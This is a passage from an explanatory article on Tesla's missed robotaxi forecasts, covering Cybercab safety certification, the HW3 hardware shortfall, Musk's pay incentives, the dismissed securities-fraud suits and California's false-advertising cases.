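Tesla wanted eight more weeks to answer and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version of Tesla's reply is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Outsiders therefore can't judge Tesla's argument. The company had also asked for confidentiality when NHTSA questioned it about the Austin service in 2025.

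A carmaker can take the safer route of asking for an exemption, which lets it sell up to 2,500 cars a year that don't fully meet federal safety standards. Tesla had not applied for one, according to WardsAuto. Zoox did apply, and NHTSA approved its request in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

The limit of 2,500 cars a year explains why Tesla avoided this route. At full capacity, its Texas factory could build that many Cybercabs in about a week, and a million would take 400 years under the limit. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes Tesla pushing ahead under outdated rules while regulators race to rewrite them. NHTSA has moved to drop the requirement for brake controls in cars that no human will drive, so Tesla may only need to keep going until the new rules arrive. If NHTSA rejects its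 certification first, Tesla could lose the use of the cars behind much of its recent growth. Regulation could matter much more for the next forecast of a million robotaxis than it did for the last one.

### Waiting for the software

The clearest evidence on whether regulation or software was the problem comes from Texas, where Tesla was free to remove its monitors at any time in 2025. Musk wanted them gone by the end of the year, but they stayed because Tesla wasn't ready to operate without them.

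Tesla's executives have mostly described this as caution. Musk called the company "paranoid" about deployment in October 2025, and in July 2026 he said he wanted to grow as fast as possible "without harm to anyone", as CTV News reported. Caution doesn't prove that the software drives badly. Serious failures may be so rare that a company has to drive a very long way to learn whether its software is good or has only avoided them by chance. Until it knows, it isn't ready to put the software in a million cars, and it is very hard to forecast how long that will take.

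Version 14.3 of the driving software for customers' cars, which Tesla released in April 2026, still needs a driver's attention. On the October earnings call, an investor asked when owners would get unsupervised driving. According to 苏, Elluswamy replied that the Cybercab and the Model Y ran the same software and that customers would soon receive it as version 15. He added that their cars would also have to connect to Tesla's geofence and fleet-management system before joining the robotaxi fleet.

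In 2019 Musk said that one over-the-air update would activate the fleet. According to Elluswamy, a car now needs the update, a mapped area to work in and a connection to Tesla's operations, all of which Tesla has to build itself.

### The computer from 2019

The million cars in the 2019 forecast were supposed to use HW3, a computer Tesla had just introduced. Musk said at the time that cars with HW3 had everything they needed to drive themselves. In April 2026 he conceded that HW3 cannot run unsupervised FSD.

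At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new reason. According to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting, he said that the HW3 computer's effective memory bandwidth was only about an eighth of that of its successor, AI4, although it was designed to have about a third. He blamed a component that another company had designed for the chip's network controller, and likened the problem to a hardware defect. About four million Teslas have HW3.

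Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, including the numbers that make up a neural network. Tesla's published figures are 68 gigabytes a second for HW3 and 224 for AI4. An eighth of AI4's figure is 28, about 40% of the published figure for HW3. If a car has to read its whole network from memory 20 times a second, the network can be no larger than 1.4 gigabytes at 28 gigabytes a second, compared with about 11 gigabytes on AI4. The smaller network has far less room for what the software has learned about unusual situations.

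This weakens the more generous reading of the 2019 forecast, in which the million referred to cars with the right equipment. Tesla later built more than a million cars with HW3, but HW3 was not the right equipment, and regulators had no part in that.

The defect doesn't explain the whole delay, though. Tesla has been building cars with AI4 since 2023, and it still took until January 2026 to carry passengers in a few of them without an employee on board. Tesla had earlier said that HW3 fell short because self-driving needed more computing power than expected. Both explanations may be true, in which case Musk was wrong in 2019 about how much computing power the job would take and how well his chip worked.

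Owners of these cars have had few answers. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reported that the company passed over a popular question about HW3 upgrades in October. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) mentions v14 Lite, a reduced version of the software for HW3, and says that Musk has suggested a discount for people who bought FSD and switch to a new car. Meanwhile, Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reported in November that Tesla had opened sales of the two-seat Cybercab to "select customers". The first private owners to earn money from a robotaxi may therefore be people who bought a new Cybercab rather than those who heard the offer in 2019.

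### What a forecast is worth

Musk also had financial reasons to be optimistic. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% on 22 January 2026 after he announced the first unsupervised rides, although the service had perhaps only eight unsupervised cars. Based on its third-quarter results, Tesla has about 3.6 billion shares, worth nearly $1.4 trillion at the October price. A 4% rise at that valuation is worth about $55 billion.

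In July the shares fell instead. They were down 13% on the afternoon after the earnings call, on course for their worst day in more than a year. CTV News said the cautious robotaxi update had probably contributed, but Tesla had published its quarterly results at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the update caused. Before the drop, Tesla's shares cost more than 166 times the profit per share that analysts expected for the coming year. That multiple was far higher than other carmakers' and depended on businesses that still barely exist.

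An earlier rise in Tesla's share price is also hard to interpret. On the April 2025 earnings call, Musk assured investors that robotaxis would launch in Austin as planned and that millions of self-driving Teslas would follow. By mid-May the shares had risen 45%, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But on the same call he had also said he would spend less time on his government job, which many investors had been hoping for.

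Musk's pay now depends directly on robotaxis. In November 2025 shareholders approved an award of Tesla shares that gives him ten years to meet a set of goals, including one million robotaxis in commercial operation. For the award, Tesla counts the cars it has delivered to customers plus "any unsupervised Robotaxis placed into commercial operation." Under that wording, neither a Bay Area car with a driver nor a customer's car waiting for an update is a robotaxi in commercial operation.

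This is stricter than anything Musk specified in 2019, but Tesla's directors gave him until 2035 to do what he had forecast for 2020. They considered it hard enough to justify one of the largest pay awards in history.

The award requires Tesla's market value to reach a series of levels, starting at $2 trillion. It does not pay Musk for forecasts, but a forecast that raises the share price helps him reach those levels. Another goal is ten million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla had 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, and customers who expect the car to drive itself soon have more reason to subscribe. The award cannot explain forecasts made before it existed, although Musk's previous award, from 2018, also depended on market value.

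The incentive explanation's weakness is that it fits almost any account of what Musk believed. A sincere optimist and a deliberate exaggerator would both have made these forecasts, and the market would have rewarded them equally. Telling them apart requires evidence of what Musk believed at the time, which investors have tried to produce in court.

### Why the judges did not call it fraud

In 2023 investors sued Tesla and Musk in California over statements about self-driving made from 2019 to 2023. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case on 30 September 2024. *Tesla wins again as lawsuit challenging Autopilot claims is dismissed* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that she regarded most of the claims as "puffery", the legal term for boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The investors pointed out that Musk had made nearly $34 billion from selling shares in those years, but the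 judge wasn't persuaded that he had profited at their expense, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

The plaintiffs amended the complaint, lost again and appealed. On 2 December 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The six-page ruling sets no precedent, but it explains clearly how a forecast can be badly wrong without being unlawful.

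To prove securities fraud, investors have to show that a statement was false or misleading when the speaker made it, so a missed deadline isn't enough. Eight of Musk's statements were about dates, and the judges held that at least four of them were clearly opinions. An opinion about the future can be fraudulent if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if it leaves out facts that make it misleading, but the investors had not plausibly alleged either. They relied partly on letters that Tesla had sent to California's motor vehicle department in late 2020 and early 2021. The judges said the letters could not show that Musk's earlier statements were false, and that Tesla had told the department Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

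That phrase also plausibly explains how he went wrong. Someone can measure quite accurately how fast software is improving and still miss the date by years if he doesn't know how good it has to be.

Investors must also show intent to deceive, or recklessness so extreme that it amounts to the same thing. Tesla had repeatedly warned them that the technology might take longer than planned, and the judges thought this made deliberate deception less likely. The judges also accepted that Musk might have sold his shares to pay for buying Twitter.

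When deciding whether to dismiss a fraud case, judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true and ask whether they would amount to fraud, so the dismissal is not a finding that Musk believed his dates. The case ended before the investors could demand internal documents or question Tesla's engineers under oath. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported that the same panel declined to rehear the case in January 2026.

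Tesla has not had special treatment. A Michigan court dismissed a similar case against General Motors over claims about Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an account by GM's own lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

In a newer lawsuit, filed six weeks after the Austin launch, shareholder Denise Morand accused Tesla, Musk and two finance chiefs of hiding the risk that the cars were dangerous. *Tesla, Elon Musk sued by shareholders over Robotaxi claims* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) lists the incidents that prompted the suit, such as speeding and entering the wrong lane during the first rides. In April 2026 Tesla asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations", according to *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe,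 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

Morand's suit can't be used to test Musk's forecast about half the population. The suit covers people who bought shares between 19 April 2023 and 22 June 2025, and he made the forecast a month after that period ended. It would be hard to sue him over the forecast anyway, because he hedged it so heavily.

Each missed forecast gave Musk another reason to doubt his method, but the judges wanted facts about what he knew when he spoke. His record is at best indirect evidence of that, so it may do little to weaken the defence of honest belief. The HW3 defect could be more relevant. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered it. If Tesla knew before he made some of his later promises about those cars, investors and customers would have a contradiction between what the company knew and what he said, which the earlier case lacked.

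### Names and advertisements

Tesla has done less well against complaints about how it describes its products. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused it of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding against Tesla and threatened to halt its sales in the state for 30 days. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

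Car buyers also have a class action under California's consumer laws, which generally don't require proof that a company meant to deceive. The trial judge allowed the buyers to sue as a group. Tesla has appealed, arguing that there isn't enough evidence that the buyers saw the statements in question (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw ‘Self-Driving’ Claim*, 2026). The judge paused the case in January 2026 while the appeal went ahead.

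These cases suggest that Musk took less legal risk in predicting what a Tesla would do next year than the company took in naming the features it was already selling. A product's name can be checked against the product on the day of sale, while a forecast can't be checked until its deadline, when the legal question is the state of mind of the person who made it.

### Whether early deadlines speed up the work

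Musk's admirers often defend him by saying that an impossible deadline gets more out of engineers than a realistic one. On this view, a team that aims for 2020 and delivers in 2026 does better than one that aims for 2030 and delivers on time.

This has some support, since Tesla missed Musk's end-of-2025 deadline for removing the Austin monitors by only about three weeks. The deadline may well have sped up the work, though the chase cars suggest that it sped up the announcement a little more than the software development.

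Manufacturing supports it too. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 and reached that rate about six months late, after what Musk called "production hell". Investors sued over that miss as well, and Teslarati reported that an appeals court threw out their case. A six-month delay is worth accepting if the pressure saved a year. But factory engineers can usually see what is slowing the line and work on it through the night. Nobody could see what the self-driving software lacked in the same way, and the 2019 forecast missed by more than five years.

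As a rough comparison, Waymo took about 11 years from its founding in 2009 to offer driverless rides to the public, without promising anything like a million cars. Tesla took a little over nine years from October 2016, when Musk promised a drive across the country by the end of the next year. Tesla was faster, but it was already working on Autopilot before 2016 and could use a decade of progress in machine learning that Waymo didn't have when it started. If the deadlines made Tesla faster, the effect was too small to see in a comparison this crude.

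The defence also applies only to what Musk told his engineers. He could have given them the same dates without announcing those dates to investors and customers, although a public promise does add pressure. The company bears the cost when a team misses an internal deadline, but some of the cost of these forecasts fell on people who bought a Tesla in 2019 or 2020 and paid extra for FSD. The computers in those cars can't do what Musk said they would, and he is now talking about a discount on another car.
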